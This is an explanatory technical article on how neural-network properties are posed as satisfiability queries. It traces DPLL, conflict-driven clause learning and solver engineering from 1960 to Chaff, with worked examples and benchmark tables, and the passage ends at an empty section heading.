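# Clause learning, DPLL(T) and linear arithmetic in the verification of neural networks

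## Neural-network properties as satisfiability questions

Neural-network verification aims to prove that a trained network behaves acceptably on every input in some set. Developers usually judge a network by running it on a large sample of inputs. Liu, Strong and colleagues (2019) point out in *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* that the input space is effectively infinite, so no sample covers it, and a network that does well on many inputs may still fail on a new one.

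Formal verification proves a property instead of testing it on a sample of inputs. One way to obtain the proof is to write the question as a logical formula and give it to a solver. DPLL(T), a solver design from the early 2000s, combines a Boolean search with a procedure for some branch of mathematics, which for neural networks is linear arithmetic. The Boolean search normally uses clause learning, which adds a rule to the formula after a dead end so that the search does not repeat the same failure. A network with two hidden neurons is enough to show why the question splits into Boolean and arithmetic parts.

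### The verification query

A verifier takes a network with fixed weights, a set of allowed inputs and a set of forbidden outputs, and checks whether any allowed input produces a forbidden output. Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts*, write this *verification query* for a network f as a pair of regions (X, Y) and ask whether some x in X has f(x) in Y. The query is SAT (satisfiable) if such an x exists and UNSAT otherwise. Linear constraints usually describe both regions.

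People who want a guarantee tend to think of it the other way round, as a promise about all inputs. Albarghouthi (2021), in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, writes such promises with a *precondition* P on the input and a *postcondition* Q on the output: whenever P(x) is true, Q(f(x)) must be true as well. The promise breaks only at an input where P is true and Q is false. The formula for the solver is therefore

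P(x) ∧ ¬Q(f(x)),

with ∧ for "and" and ¬ for "not", which is also how *MUC-G4* (2025) states the problem.

The property is negated because a satisfiability solver searches for a single solution and cannot directly check each of infinitely many inputs. A property holds for every allowed input exactly when no allowed input violates it, so the solver searches for a violation. If it finds one, the answer is SAT, and the solution is a counterexample, a concrete input on which the network violates the property. If it proves that none exists, the answer is UNSAT, and the property holds.

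An "unsatisfiable" result means that the property holds. Papers differ in which set of outputs they name. Elsaleh and colleagues use Y for the outputs to avoid, and *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) uses Q for the same purpose, whereas Liu and colleagues use Y for the outputs that the network should produce. The organisers of VNN-COMP, the annual competition for these tools, treat every specification as the definition of a counterexample, according to the report by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026).

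SAT answers are much easier to check than UNSAT answers. As *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) points out, anyone can confirm a SAT answer by running the satisfying input through the network. An UNSAT answer covers a whole region, so it needs a proof certificate. The competition rules reflect this difference. When two tools disagree, the organisers put the burden of proof on the one that reported a violation, which must supply a working counterexample.

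### Robustness and an aircraft rule

Researchers have studied *local robustness* more than any other property. It requires that a small change to an input not change the network's classification. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) defines a network as δ-locally robust at a point x if it assigns the same label to every x′ that differs from x by at most δ in each coordinate. One of Albarghouthi's examples is a handwritten 7 stored as 784 greyscale pixels with values between 0 and 1. If every pixel can change by up to 0.1, the condition on a single pixel, |x′ − x| ≤ 0.1, amounts to two linear inequalities, so 1,568 inequalities describe the allowed region. The property is that the output for 7 stays larger than each of the other nine outputs. Its negation is that at least one of the nine is at least as large as the output for 7. This is an "or" of nine inequalities, so a verifier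 can run nine queries, one for each inequality, or a single query that contains the "or".

Control problems lead to a different kind of rule. Katz and colleagues worked with networks from a prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft that VNN-COMP still used as a benchmark in 2026. Each network takes five numbers (the distance to an intruding aircraft, two angles and the two speeds) and returns a score for each of five advisories. The lowest score marks the recommended advisory. One rule concerns an intruder that is far away and much slower: if the distance is at least 55,947.691 feet, the aircraft's own speed is at least 1,145 feet per second and the intruder's speed is at most 60 feet per second, then the score for "clear of conflict" must be at most 1,500. The query keeps the input conditions and replaces the output condition with its opposite, a score above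 1,500, so a single inequality defines the forbidden region.

Some properties compare two runs of a network. Katz and colleagues define one such property, global robustness, which covers all inputs at once. Checking it requires two copies of the network, which doubles the number of neurons, and they could prove it only for small networks.

Each of these properties covers only part of what it means for a network to be correct. Someone has to choose which requirements to verify because, as Albarghouthi observes, nobody can define mathematically what it is to recognise a cat. Albarghouthi is among those who think choosing the requirements is harder than checking them. An UNSAT answer proves only that the network meets the requirement as written.

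### From network to formula

A *Boolean formula* combines variables that are true or false with "and" (∧), "or" (∨) and "not" (¬). A *literal* is a variable or its negation, a *clause* is an "or" of literals, and a formula in *conjunctive normal form* (CNF) is an "and" of clauses. The formula (p ∨ q) ∧ ¬p ∧ ¬q is in CNF and has three clauses. It is unsatisfiable, because ¬p and ¬q are true only if both variables are false, and then p ∨ q is false.

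Networks compute with real numbers, which Boolean variables cannot express. In *linear real arithmetic*, a formula can contain a linear inequality, such as x + 3y + z ≤ 10, in place of a Boolean variable. The problem of finding a solution to such a formula is called satisfiability modulo theories (SMT), and the theory here is linear real arithmetic.

Most of a network fits into this language directly. A neuron first computes a weighted sum of values from the preceding layer and adds a constant, its bias, and that is a linear equation. What does not fit is the activation function that follows. The usual one in this literature is the *rectified linear unit*, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which has two *phases*. The neuron is *active* when z is positive, and its output then equals z. Otherwise it is *inactive* and its output is zero. Each phase is linear on its own, so the only obstacle is the choice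 between them, and a Boolean variable can carry that choice. Let v mean "z > 0". A neuron with input z and output y then becomes

(¬v ∨ y = z) ∧ (v ∨ y = 0).

The left-hand part forces y = z when v is true, and the right-hand part forces y = 0 when v is false. The formula for a whole network combines such pieces, and its length grows only linearly with the number of neurons and connections.

The encoding also covers the max-pooling layers of image networks because, as Liu and colleagues point out, max(x, y) = ReLU(x − y) + y. Linear constraints can enclose the curve of a smooth function such as the sigmoid but cannot reproduce it, so a solution to the formula may not correspond to anything the network does. An UNSAT answer is still reliable, because the enclosure includes every real behaviour of the network.

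That difference is the usual reason for distinguishing soundness from completeness in a verifier. A verifier is *sound* if it is never wrong when it answers, and *complete* if it always answers, given enough time. (Liu and colleagues instead apply soundness only to the answer "holds" and count a false alarm as a failure of completeness.) A method that uses loose enclosures can be sound and is often fast, but it has to return "unknown" on some properties. An exact ReLU encoding combined with a solver that decides every formula of linear real arithmetic gives a verifier that is both sound and complete.

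Both are statements about real numbers, but a deployed network computes with rounded, floating-point ones. Ladner and colleagues concede that whether a point very close to the boundary of a property counts as a counterexample can depend on the numerical details of execution. For 2026 the organisers fixed the software version, the platform and the tolerance. This makes borderline verdicts repeatable, but their meaning still depends on the implementation.

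### A network small enough to work by hand

Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer (2023), in *A DPLL(T) Framework for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*, explain their verifier on a network with two inputs, two hidden ReLU neurons and one output:

- x3 = ReLU(−0.5x1 + 0.5x2 + 1)
- x4 = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1)
- x5 = −x3 + x4 − 1

The input x1 ranges over [−1, 1] and x2 over [−2, 2]. The property is x5 ≤ 0, so the query keeps the input ranges and the three equations and adds x5 > 0. Two Boolean variables record the phases: v3 means "x3 is active", that is, −0.5x1 + 0.5x2 + 1 > 0, and v4 means "x4 is active", that is, x1 + x2 − 1 > 0. (Some papers count an input of exactly zero as active. The output is zero either way.)

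The method that takes the least computation is *bound propagation*, which computes a guaranteed range for each neuron, layer by layer. Its simplest form uses intervals. Over the allowed inputs, −0.5x1 lies in [−0.5, 0.5] and 0.5x2 lies in [−1, 1], so after adding the bias of 1, the input of x3 lies in [−0.5, 2.5]. The input of x4 is at least −1 − 2 − 1 = −4 and at most 1 + 2 − 1 = 2.

A neuron is active for every allowed network input if the lower bound on the neuron's own input is above zero, and always inactive if the upper bound is zero or less. In either case, the formula needs no choice for that neuron. For example, if x2 ranged only over [0, 2], the input of x3 would lie in [0.5, 2.5] and v3 would be true. On the full region, however, both intervals contain both negative and positive values. *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification* (2026) calls such neurons *unstable*,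 which is the common term.

The bounds still give an upper limit on the output. Since ReLU cuts off negative values, x3 lies in [0, 2.5] and x4 in [0, 2]. The output is largest when x3 is smallest and x4 is largest, which gives x5 ≤ −0 + 2 − 1 = 1. This bound is correct but too weak to prove the property, because it allows an output between 0 and 1, which the property forbids.

No input produces an output close to 1. The bound comes from combining x3 = 0 with x4 = 2, but x4 reaches 2 only when x1 = 1 and x2 = 2, where x3 is 1.5 and the output is −0.5. Interval arithmetic treats the two neurons as independent, although both depend on the same two inputs.

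### Four cases, or 2ⁿ

Fixing the phases removes the looseness, because once v3 and v4 have values, each ReLU is either the identity or zero, and only linear constraints on x1 and x2 remain. The two unstable neurons allow four combinations of phases, few enough to check individually.

| v3 | v4 | x5 in this case | Upper limit on x5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| true | true | 1.5x1 + 0.5x2 − 3 | −0.5, reached at x1 = 1, x2 = 2 |
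| true | false | 0.5x1 − 0.5x2 − 2 | below −1 |
| false | true | no allowed input | none |
| false | false | −1 | −1 |

x3 cannot be inactive while x4 is active. An inactive x3 requires x2 ≤ x1 − 2, and x1 is at most 1, so x2 is at most −1. An active x4 requires x2 > 1 − x1, and 1 − x1 is at least 0, so x2 must be positive. In the other three cases x5 stays negative, so the query is UNSAT and the property holds.

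The same enumeration would decide a query on any ReLU network, but it is impractical in general because n undecided neurons leave up to 2ⁿ combinations. Three hundred undecided neurons, a small number by current standards, could leave about 2 × 10⁹⁰ combinations. Katz and colleagues report that solvers given the straightforward encoding run into this growth in practice as well as in theory. The problem is NP-complete, and every known algorithm for it takes exponential time in the worst case.

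Once all phases are fixed, the network's part of the formula contains no disjunctions, and linear programming can decide what remains in polynomial time. The hard part is choosing the phases. DPLL(T) suits this problem because it combines a Boolean search, which can choose the phases, with a theory solver, which can test each choice using linear arithmetic.

How long the search takes depends on what the solver learns from a failure. Suppose it first tries v4 = false and leaves x3 undecided. Then x4 is zero and x5 = −x3 − 1, and since x3 is never negative, x5 is at most −1. This rules out a counterexample in two rows of the table at once. Any counterexample must therefore make v4 true, and the solver can add the single-literal clause v4 to the formula.

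## From DPLL to clause learning, 1960 to 1999

Boolean satisfiability programs did not generally record their failures in this way until the mid-1990s. Clause learning improves a search method that is more than thirty years older and comes from early attempts to prove mathematical theorems by computer.

### Elimination and splitting

*A Computing Procedure for Quantification Theory* (Davis and Putnam, 1960) describes a procedure for proving theorems of first-order logic, which extends Boolean logic with "for all" and "there exists". The procedure negates the theorem and substitutes concrete terms for the variables in every possible way, which produces a growing list of formulas without quantifiers. If the first n formulas are jointly unsatisfiable for some n, the theorem holds.

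This requires a test that can handle large Boolean formulas, and the existing tests could not. A truth table for k variables has 2ᵏ rows. P. C. Gilmore's program for the IBM 704 computer expanded the formula into an "or" of "and"s, which can also grow exponentially. Davis and Putnam kept the formula in CNF and simplified it with three rules:

- *One-literal rule.* If a clause consists of a single literal, make that literal true. Delete every clause that contains it, and delete its negation from the remaining clauses. Repeated use of this rule is now called unit propagation.
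- *Affirmative-negative rule.* If a variable occurs only without negation, or only with it, choose the value that makes all those occurrences true and delete the clauses. The modern name is the pure literal rule.
- *Elimination rule.* To remove a variable p, write the formula as (A ∨ p) ∧ (B ∨ ¬p) ∧ R, where A, B and R do not contain p. Replace it with (A ∨ B) ∧ R, which is satisfiable exactly when the original is.

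A and B are each a conjunction of clauses, so converting A ∨ B back to CNF requires pairing every clause of A with every clause of B. If p occurs in ten clauses and ¬p in ten others, the rule removes twenty clauses and can add a hundred. Davis and Putnam pointed out that the number of steps grows only linearly with the number of variables, and they expected the formulas to stay manageable in practice. They took 30 minutes to solve by hand an example that Gilmore's program had not solved after running for 21 minutes.

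George Logemann and Donald Loveland then programmed the method for an IBM 704 with 32,768 words of fast memory, and elimination used too much of it. In 1962 Davis, Logemann and Loveland, in *A Machine Program for Theorem-Proving*, reported that elimination quickly made the clauses longer and more numerous, and that many were duplicates. They replaced it with a *splitting rule*, which states that the formula is unsatisfiable exactly when A ∧ R and B ∧ R are both unsatisfiable. A ∧ R is what remains of the formula when p is false, and B ∧ R when p is true. The program worked on one of the two and wrote the other to magnetic tape, which it used as a stack. Another advantage of splitting was that it often produced new one-literal clauses, which elimination seldom did.

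Both rules had precedents. In *The Early History of Automated Deduction*, Davis (2001) recalls that splitting appears in an unpublished report he and Putnam wrote for the US National Security Agency in 1958, and he traces elimination to a 1937 dissertation by A. Blake. Both versions of the procedure were called "Davis–Putnam", which still causes confusion. The version with splitting is now called DPLL, after all four authors, and "Davis–Putnam" in papers from the 1990s usually refers to this version.

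The 1962 program proved Gilmore's difficult example in under two minutes, but it failed to prove an elementary fact of group theory, that a left inverse is also a right inverse. The proof needed at least 3,003 of the generated formulas, and the program could produce only about 1,300. Its Boolean test worked well, but the substitution step generated too many irrelevant formulas. Davis later called it "rather naive" to have thought that satisfiability testing was the main obstacle to proving theorems. The test stayed in use longer than the theorem prover because many other problems translate directly into Boolean formulas.

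### The DPLL search

A present-day version of DPLL leaves the clauses unchanged and keeps a partial assignment, a list of the variables that have values so far. Without the pure literal rule, the procedure is:

```
DPLL(formula, assignment):
    while some clause has one unassigned literal
          and all its other literals are false:
        make that literal true                       (propagate)
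    if all literals of some clause are false:
        return UNSAT
    if every variable has a value:
        return SAT
    choose an unassigned variable p                  (decide)
    if DPLL(formula, assignment with p true) = SAT:
        return SAT
    return DPLL(formula, assignment with p false)    (backtrack)
```

A clause whose literals are all false is a *conflict*, since assigning more variables cannot make it true. Each decision starts a new decision level, and a variable set by propagation belongs to the level current at the time. Level 0 holds the values that follow without any decision. The search needs little memory, because the stack is never deeper than the number of variables. It is also complete, since it tries both values of every variable it decides on.

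The weakness of DPLL is that it keeps nothing from a failed branch except the fact that the branch failed. Consider this formula:

(¬a ∨ ¬x ∨ y) ∧ (¬a ∨ ¬x ∨ ¬y) ∧ (¬a ∨ x ∨ y) ∧ (¬a ∨ x ∨ ¬y) ∧ (a ∨ b ∨ c)

If a is true, the first four clauses cannot all be true, whatever the values of x and y. Suppose the solver takes the variables in alphabetical order and tries "true" first. It sets a, b and c to true, and nothing propagates. It then sets x to true, the first clause forces y to be true, and the second clause becomes false. When it sets x to false, the third clause forces y to be true and the fourth becomes false. The solver returns to its most recent open choice, sets c to false and reaches the same two conflicts. It then sets b to false and reaches them again for each value of c. It reconsiders a only after eight conflicts, although b and c played no part in any of them.

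Each additional irrelevant variable between a and x doubles the number of conflicts, so twenty irrelevant variables would produce about two million. A different variable order would avoid the waste here, but in a formula with thousands of variables, a solver cannot tell in advance which ones matter.

### What caused the conflict

Two groups published a remedy at nearly the same time. João Marques-Silva and Karem Sakallah worked on integrated circuit design, where engineers use satisfiability to find inputs that reveal manufacturing faults. *GRASP* (Marques Silva and Sakallah, 1996) presented a solver of the same name, short for "Generic seaRch Algorithm for the Satisfiability Problem". Roberto Bayardo and Robert Schrag came from constraint satisfaction, a branch of artificial intelligence that had long used similar techniques. *Using CSP Look-Back Techniques to Solve Real-World SAT Instances*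 (Bayardo and Schrag, 1997) added those techniques to DPLL. Both solvers identify the assignments that caused a conflict and express the result as a new clause.

To find the causes of a conflict, a solver has to record why each variable has its value. It does this in an *implication graph*, which has a node for every assignment. When a clause forces a literal, the solver stores the clause as the *reason* for the new value and adds edges to the new node from the assignments that made the clause's other literals false. A decision has no reason and no incoming edges. At a conflict, the solver adds one more node, with edges from all the assignments that made the conflicting clause false.

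Duong and colleagues illustrate the analysis with four clauses, whose variables are unrelated to the phases v3 and v4 of the small network:

- c1 = (¬v1 ∨ v2)
- c2 = (¬v1 ∨ v3 ∨ v5)
- c3 = (¬v2 ∨ v4)
- c4 = (¬v3 ∨ ¬v4)

The variable v5 became false at level 3. Levels 4 and 5 contain decisions on other variables, and at level 6 the solver decides to make v1 true. Propagation then proceeds as follows.

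| Assignment | Level | Reason | Assignments that forced it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| v5 false | 3 | (earlier) | |
| v1 true | 6 | decision | |
| v2 true | 6 | c1 | v1 true |
| v4 true | 6 | c3 | v2 true |
| v3 true | 6 | c2 | v1 true, v5 false |
| conflict | 6 | c4 | v3 true, v4 true |

The conflicting clause c4 names v3 and v4, which are only the immediate causes. The solver traces them back with the *resolution rule*, which combines two clauses that contain a variable with opposite signs:

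from (A ∨ p) and (B ∨ ¬p), derive (A ∨ B).

This is the operation inside Davis and Putnam's elimination rule. Elimination applies it to every pair of clauses that contain p and ¬p, whereas conflict analysis applies it only to clauses that took part in the failure. The solver starts with the conflicting clause. At each step it finds the literal whose variable received its value last and resolves the clause with the reason for that value:

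1. In c4 = (¬v3 ∨ ¬v4), the latest variable is v3, and its reason is c2. Resolving on v3 gives (¬v1 ∨ ¬v4 ∨ v5).
2. The latest variable is now v4, and its reason is c3. Resolving on v4 gives (¬v1 ∨ ¬v2 ∨ v5).
3. The latest variable is now v2, and its reason is c1. Resolving on v2 gives (¬v1 ∨ v5).

The analysis stops here because the clause has exactly one literal from the current level, ¬v1. Such a clause is called an *asserting clause*. Its *backjump level* is the highest level among its other literals, or level 0 if it has no others. Here the other literal is v5, so the backjump level is 3. The solver adds (¬v1 ∨ v5) to the formula and undoes everything from levels 4, 5 and 6. Since v5 is still false, ¬v1 is the new clause's only unassigned literal, and propagation makes v1 false at level 3.

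Plain DPLL would also have made v1 false next, but at level 6, so the assignment would have held only under the current choices at levels 4 and 5. After changing either choice, it could have guessed v1 true again and repeated the failure. The learned clause prevents this for as long as v5 is false. Unit propagation on the original four clauses could not have done so, because when only v5 has a value, c2 still has two unassigned literals and forces nothing. If v1 becomes true first, the learned clause only saves steps, since the original clauses already force v5 to be true through v2, v4 and v3.

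### The first unique implication point

In the worked conflict, the analysis went all the way back to the decision, but it can often stop sooner. A *unique implication point* is an assignment at the current level that lies on every path in the implication graph from the current decision to the conflict. The decision itself is always one. The *first* unique implication point is the one closest to the conflict, and the analysis reaches it as soon as the clause contains a single literal from the current level. In the worked conflict it is v1, because one path runs through v2 and v4, the other through v3, and the two share no assignment after v1.

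The two points differ in an example from the GRASP papers, with the variables renamed. The clauses are (¬u1 ∨ u2), (¬u1 ∨ u3 ∨ u9), (¬u2 ∨ ¬u3 ∨ u4), (¬u4 ∨ u5 ∨ u10), (¬u4 ∨ u6 ∨ u11) and (¬u5 ∨ ¬u6). The variable u9 is already false at level 1, and u10 and u11 are already false at level 3. Making u1 true at level 6 forces u2 and u3, which together force u4. Then u4 forces u5 and u6, which contradicts the last clause.

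Every path from the decision u1 to this conflict passes through u4. Two resolutions produce (¬u4 ∨ u10 ∨ u11), and a solver that stops at the first unique implication point learns this clause. Three more resolutions would lead back to u1 and produce (¬u1 ∨ u9 ∨ u10 ∨ u11). The shorter clause does not depend on u9 and applies whenever u4 becomes true, whether or not u1 was the cause. Marques Silva and Sakallah noted that a single traversal of the graph finds all unique implication points in linear time.

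The complete procedure is conflict-driven clause learning, or CDCL. It replaces DPLL's recursion with a loop:

```
CDCL(formula):
    level = 0
    repeat:
        propagate, storing the reason for each forced literal
        if some clause is false:
            if level = 0: return UNSAT
            resolve backwards until the clause is asserting
            add the clause to the formula
            level = backjump level of the clause
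            undo all assignments above that level
        else if every variable has a value:
            return SAT
        else:
            level = level + 1
            choose an unassigned variable and guess its value
```

On the five-clause formula with the irrelevant variables b and c, this loop reaches two conflicts instead of eight. At the first conflict, it resolves the first two clauses on y and learns (¬a ∨ ¬x). It then backjumps to level 1, where a became true, which undoes the guesses for b and c, and the learned clause makes x false. Propagation immediately produces a second conflict, between the third and fourth clauses. Resolving those on y gives (¬a ∨ x), and resolving that with the first learned clause gives ¬a. The solver returns to level 0 and makes a false. More irrelevant variables between a and x would add no conflicts.

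### Why the answers stay correct

Adding learned clauses to a formula does not remove any of its solutions, so an UNSAT answer reached with them also holds for the original formula. The solver derives these clauses by resolution, which combines (A ∨ p) and (B ∨ ¬p) into A ∨ B. In any assignment that makes both clauses true, B must be true if p is true, and A must be true if p is false, so A ∨ B is true in either case. The same argument applies to every resolution step, including steps that use clauses from earlier conflicts, so every learned clause follows from the original formula. The guesses that led to a conflict determine which clause the solver learns, but the clause follows from the formula regardless of those guesses.

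The analysis also always reaches an asserting clause. Each resolution removes the most recently assigned literal and adds only literals assigned earlier, so the analysis works backward through the assignments. In the worst case, it continues until the current decision's literal is the only one left from the current level.

Termination is less obvious than for DPLL, because a backjump can discard many assignments unrelated to the conflict. The proof uses a list of how many variables have values at level 0, level 1 and so on, and compares such lists in dictionary order. Propagation raises the last number, and a decision appends a new one. A backjump deletes the numbers after the backjump level, but the learned clause then forces one more value at that level, which raises its number and leaves earlier numbers unchanged. Every round of the loop therefore moves the list forward in dictionary order.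 Finitely many variables allow only finitely many lists, so the search must stop. The argument holds even if the solver later deletes learned clauses, but not if it also restarts from scratch, as later solvers do.

If the loop stops with a value for every variable and no false clause, it has found a solution. If it stops at level 0, it has reached a contradiction without any guesses, so the formula is unsatisfiable. In *GRASP*, a 1999 journal article about the same solver, Marques-Silva and Sakallah proved completeness differently. They showed that each jump skips only assignments that make the learned clause false, so a jump can never pass over a solution.

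### How the first solvers differed

After a conflict, GRASP first cleared only the current level, where the new clause gave the decision variable the opposite value. In the worked conflict, GRASP would have made v1 false at level 6 and kept levels 4 and 5. If the opposite value also led to a conflict, the second analysis produced a clause with no literal from the current level, and GRASP then jumped back to the highest level in that clause. GRASP could also learn several clauses from one conflict, one for each pair of neighbouring unique implication points.

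Bayardo and Schrag's program stored a reason for each value it ruled out. When clauses ruled out both values of a variable, it resolved the two reasons and backed up to the most recently assigned variable in the result. If both values of that variable were also ruled out, it resolved again and backed up further.

Both groups had to limit how many learned clauses they kept, because the number can grow exponentially with the number of variables and each additional clause slows propagation. GRASP kept clauses up to a fixed length and deleted longer ones once they no longer forced a value. Bayardo and Schrag compared two policies. *Size-bounded* learning of order i keeps clauses with at most i variables. *Relevance-bounded* learning of order i also keeps a longer clause, but only while at most i of its variables have changed assignment since the solver derived it.

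### The experiments of 1996 and 1997

Marques Silva and Sakallah compared GRASP with two programs that did not learn from conflicts: TEGUS, a tool for generating circuit tests, and POSIT, a highly optimised version of DPLL. Each program had 10,000 seconds per formula on a SPARC 5 workstation, and GRASP kept learned clauses of up to 20 literals. The BF and SSA families encode circuit faults, and the others come from the DIMACS challenge, a public benchmark collection. The times below are totals for each family, with each unsolved formula counted as 10,000 seconds.

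| Family | Formulas | GRASP | TEGUS | POSIT |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BF-1355 | 149 | 149 solved, 126 s | 53 solved, 993,915 s | 64 solved, 946,127 s |
| BF-2670 | 53 | 53 solved, 68 s | 25 solved, 295,410 s | 53 solved, 2,971 s |
| SSA-2670 | 12 | 12 solved, 52 s | 0 solved, 120,000 s | 12 solved, 2,826 s |
| AIM-200 | 24 | 24 solved, 11 s | 23 solved, 14,059 s | 13 solved, 117,991 s |
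| PRET | 8 | 8 solved, 18 s | 4 solved, 42,579 s | 4 solved, 40,691 s |
| JNH | 50 | 50 solved, 21 s | 50 solved, 6,055 s | 50 solved, 0.8 s |
| PAR-16 | 10 | 10 solved, 9,844 s | 10 solved, 9,983 s | 10 solved, 72 s |

In tests on seven circuit-fault families from the University of California, Santa Cruz, GRASP solved all 325 formulas, POSIT 240 and TEGUS 187. On one formula, bf1355-638, GRASP finished in 0.32 seconds after 11 backtracks, 7 of which skipped at least one level, while POSIT and TEGUS ran out of time. On another formula, dubois100, GRASP's longest jump skipped back 67 levels, and the learned clauses made the formula about eleven times its original size.

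GRASP was slower than POSIT on JNH and PAR-16. On most of these formulas it searched about as much as POSIT but spent extra time on the bookkeeping for conflict analysis. On ii16b1 it backtracked 88,325 times and ran out of time, whereas the other two programs each needed less than 22 seconds. The paper also cautioned that these tests withheld the circuit structure that TEGUS normally uses, and that TEGUS would probably be faster on the many easy faults in real use.

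A further experiment varied the maximum length of the clauses that GRASP kept, from 0 to 100 literals. The number of backtracks fell as the limit rose. Running time fell at first and then rose, because handling long clauses took more time than the reduced search saved. The best limit for the circuit formulas was about 30 literals.

These comparisons were between whole programs, which differed in more than learning. Bayardo and Schrag isolated the effect of learning better by switching techniques on and off within one solver. They ran each variant 100 times per formula with different random seeds and a limit of ten minutes per run. The table gives the share of runs that failed and the average time of the successful runs for two unsatisfiable circuit formulas and a satisfiable encoding of the Tower of Hanoi puzzle.

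| Variant | bf1355-075 | ssa2670-141 | hanoi4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain DPLL | 100% failed | 100% failed | 100% failed |
| With backjumping only | 0% failed, 115 s | 23% failed, 415 s | 94% failed, 325 s |
| With size-bounded learning, order 4 | 0% failed, 0.5 s | 4% failed, 278 s | 79% failed, 227 s |
| With relevance-bounded learning, order 4 | 0% failed, 0.6 s | 0% failed, 46 s | 1% failed, 183 s |

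Backjumping alone made the first formula solvable, and keeping the learned clauses then made the solver about 200 times faster. Which clauses it kept also mattered. On hanoi4, one of the two learning policies with the same bound failed in 79 of 100 runs, and the other failed in 1. Only relevance-bounded learning of order 4 solved hanoi5, a larger puzzle, and it did so in 4 of 100 runs.

Bayardo and Schrag also compared their solver with WSAT, a local search program that starts from a random assignment and changes one variable at a time. In the mid-1990s such programs worked better on many large satisfiable formulas, but they cannot prove that a formula has no solution. With learning, DPLL matched or beat WSAT on most of the planning problems tested, and it also returned UNSAT, the answer that proves a property in verification. For one logistics problem, it proved in about three minutes that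 no shorter plan existed, while the DPLL solver Tableau had run for more than 12 hours without an answer.

Learning did not help on every formula. WSAT easily solved some circuit-synthesis formulas that no variant of the DPLL solver could solve, and one small unsatisfiable formula with 590 variables took 18 hours. On hard random formulas with three literals per clause, learning brought little benefit. According to Bayardo and Schrag, useful short clauses exist in those formulas too, but deriving them takes long chains of inference. In many formulas from real applications, a conflict leads to a short clause after only a few resolutions.

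## Clause-learning solvers since 2001: engineering and limits

By 1999 learning had made many searches far shorter, but each step was still slow. Moskewicz, Madigan and colleagues reported in *Chaff*, a 2001 paper about a solver of the same name, that solvers spend more than 90% of their time on unit propagation on most problems. Chaff analysed conflicts much as GRASP did, but gained its speed from faster propagation and a decision rule that takes little time to apply.

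### Two watched literals

A clause affects propagation only when all but one of its literals are false. A solver can detect this by counting the false literals in each clause, but it must update the count whenever a literal in the clause becomes false and whenever backtracking unassigns one. In a clause of 20 literals, the first 18 updates trigger no propagation.

Chaff instead picks two non-false literals in each clause and *watches* them. While neither is false, the clause cannot force a value, so the solver ignores it. When a watched literal becomes false, the solver visits the clause and looks for another non-false literal to watch in its place. If there is none, the other watched literal must be true. The table shows this process for the clause (a ∨ b ∨ c ∨ d ∨ e) during a short search.

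| Event | Work on this clause | Watched afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Start | choose any two literals | a, e |
| a becomes false | visit, replace a with b | b, e |
| c becomes false | none | b, e |
| e becomes false | visit, replace e with d | b, d |
| b becomes false | visit, find no replacement, make d true | b, d |
| Backtracking erases the values of b, c, d and e | none | b, d |
| c and e become false again | none | b, d |

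The solver does no work on this clause when it backtracks, because backtracking only erases values, and erasing a value cannot make a watched literal false. The only case that needs care is after the clause has forced d, when the watched literal b is false. The solver assigned d at the same decision level at which b became false, and it undoes whole levels, so it never erases d while leaving b false. With a counter, the solver would have made three updates to this clause while backtracking and two more in the last row.

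The last row shows a second saving, since the solver had to visit the clause the first time e became false but not the second time. An earlier solver, SATO, also watched two literals per clause but could move the watches only towards each other, so it had to move them back when it backtracked.

### Choosing the next variable

Chaff's decision rule is called VSIDS, for "variable state independent decaying sum". Every literal has a counter that starts at zero. When the solver adds a clause, it raises the counters of the literals in it, and at each decision it sets the unassigned literal with the highest counter to true. Periodically it divides all counters by a constant. If the constant is 2, the counter of a literal from 40 old clauses falls from 40 to 5 after three divisions, and a literal from six recent clauses overtakes it. The rule therefore favors variables involved in recent conflicts.

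The popular earlier rule, DLIS, picked the literal that occurred most often in clauses not yet satisfied, a count that changes with every assignment. VSIDS counters change only when the solver learns a clause or divides the counters. Moskewicz and colleagues report that VSIDS made Chaff about ten times faster on the hardest problems without slowing it on simpler ones.

"Chaff: Engineering an Efficient SAT Solver" compares Chaff with GRASP and SATO on formulas from microprocessor verification, mostly with a limit of 1,000 seconds per formula. The other solvers failed so often on some families of formulas that the comparison stopped early, so the paper's table sometimes lists fewer attempts.

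| Family | Formulas | GRASP solved | SATO solved | Chaff |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SSS 1.0 | 48 | 43 | 43 | all, 48 s in total |
| SSS 1.0a | 8 | 2 | 2 | all, 20 s |
| SSS-SAT 1.0 | 100 | not competitive | 9 of 41 tried | all, 457 s |
| FVP-UNSAT 1.0 | 4 | 1 of 3 tried | 1 of 3 tried | all, 735 s |
| VLIW-SAT 1.0 | 100 | 1 of 20 tried | 1 of 20 tried | all, 3,143 s |

Chaff was about as fast as the other solvers on easier formulas. Moskewicz and colleagues reported that it was one to two orders of magnitude faster on difficult ones, and they attributed this speedup to engineering rather than a better way of learning.

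### Restarts and saved phases

Chaff occasionally *restarts*, which means that it erases every assignment and begins again at level 0, keeping the learned clauses and the VSIDS counters. It may restart thousands of times on a hard formula. The original argument for restarts was that the running time of a backtracking search varies enormously with small changes in the order of decisions, so abandoning an unlucky run saves time on average. Researchers no longer accept this explanation for clause-learning solvers, according to *Towards a Complexity-theoretic Understanding of Restarts in SAT solvers* (2020).

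Audemard and Simon give another explanation in *Predicting Learnt Clauses Quality in Modern SAT Solvers* (2009). On their account, after a restart, a solver often returns to the same part of the search space with its decisions in a different order. *Phase saving*, which Pipatsrisawat and Darwiche introduced in 2007, makes this return likely. The solver stores each variable's last value and reuses it when it next decides on that variable. A backjump or restart often erases a good partial solution to a part of the formula unrelated to the conflict, and the stored values let the solver rebuild it without a new search.

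A solver that both restarts and deletes learned clauses may never terminate, so Chaff by default lengthens the interval between restarts as the search goes on.

### Which clauses to keep

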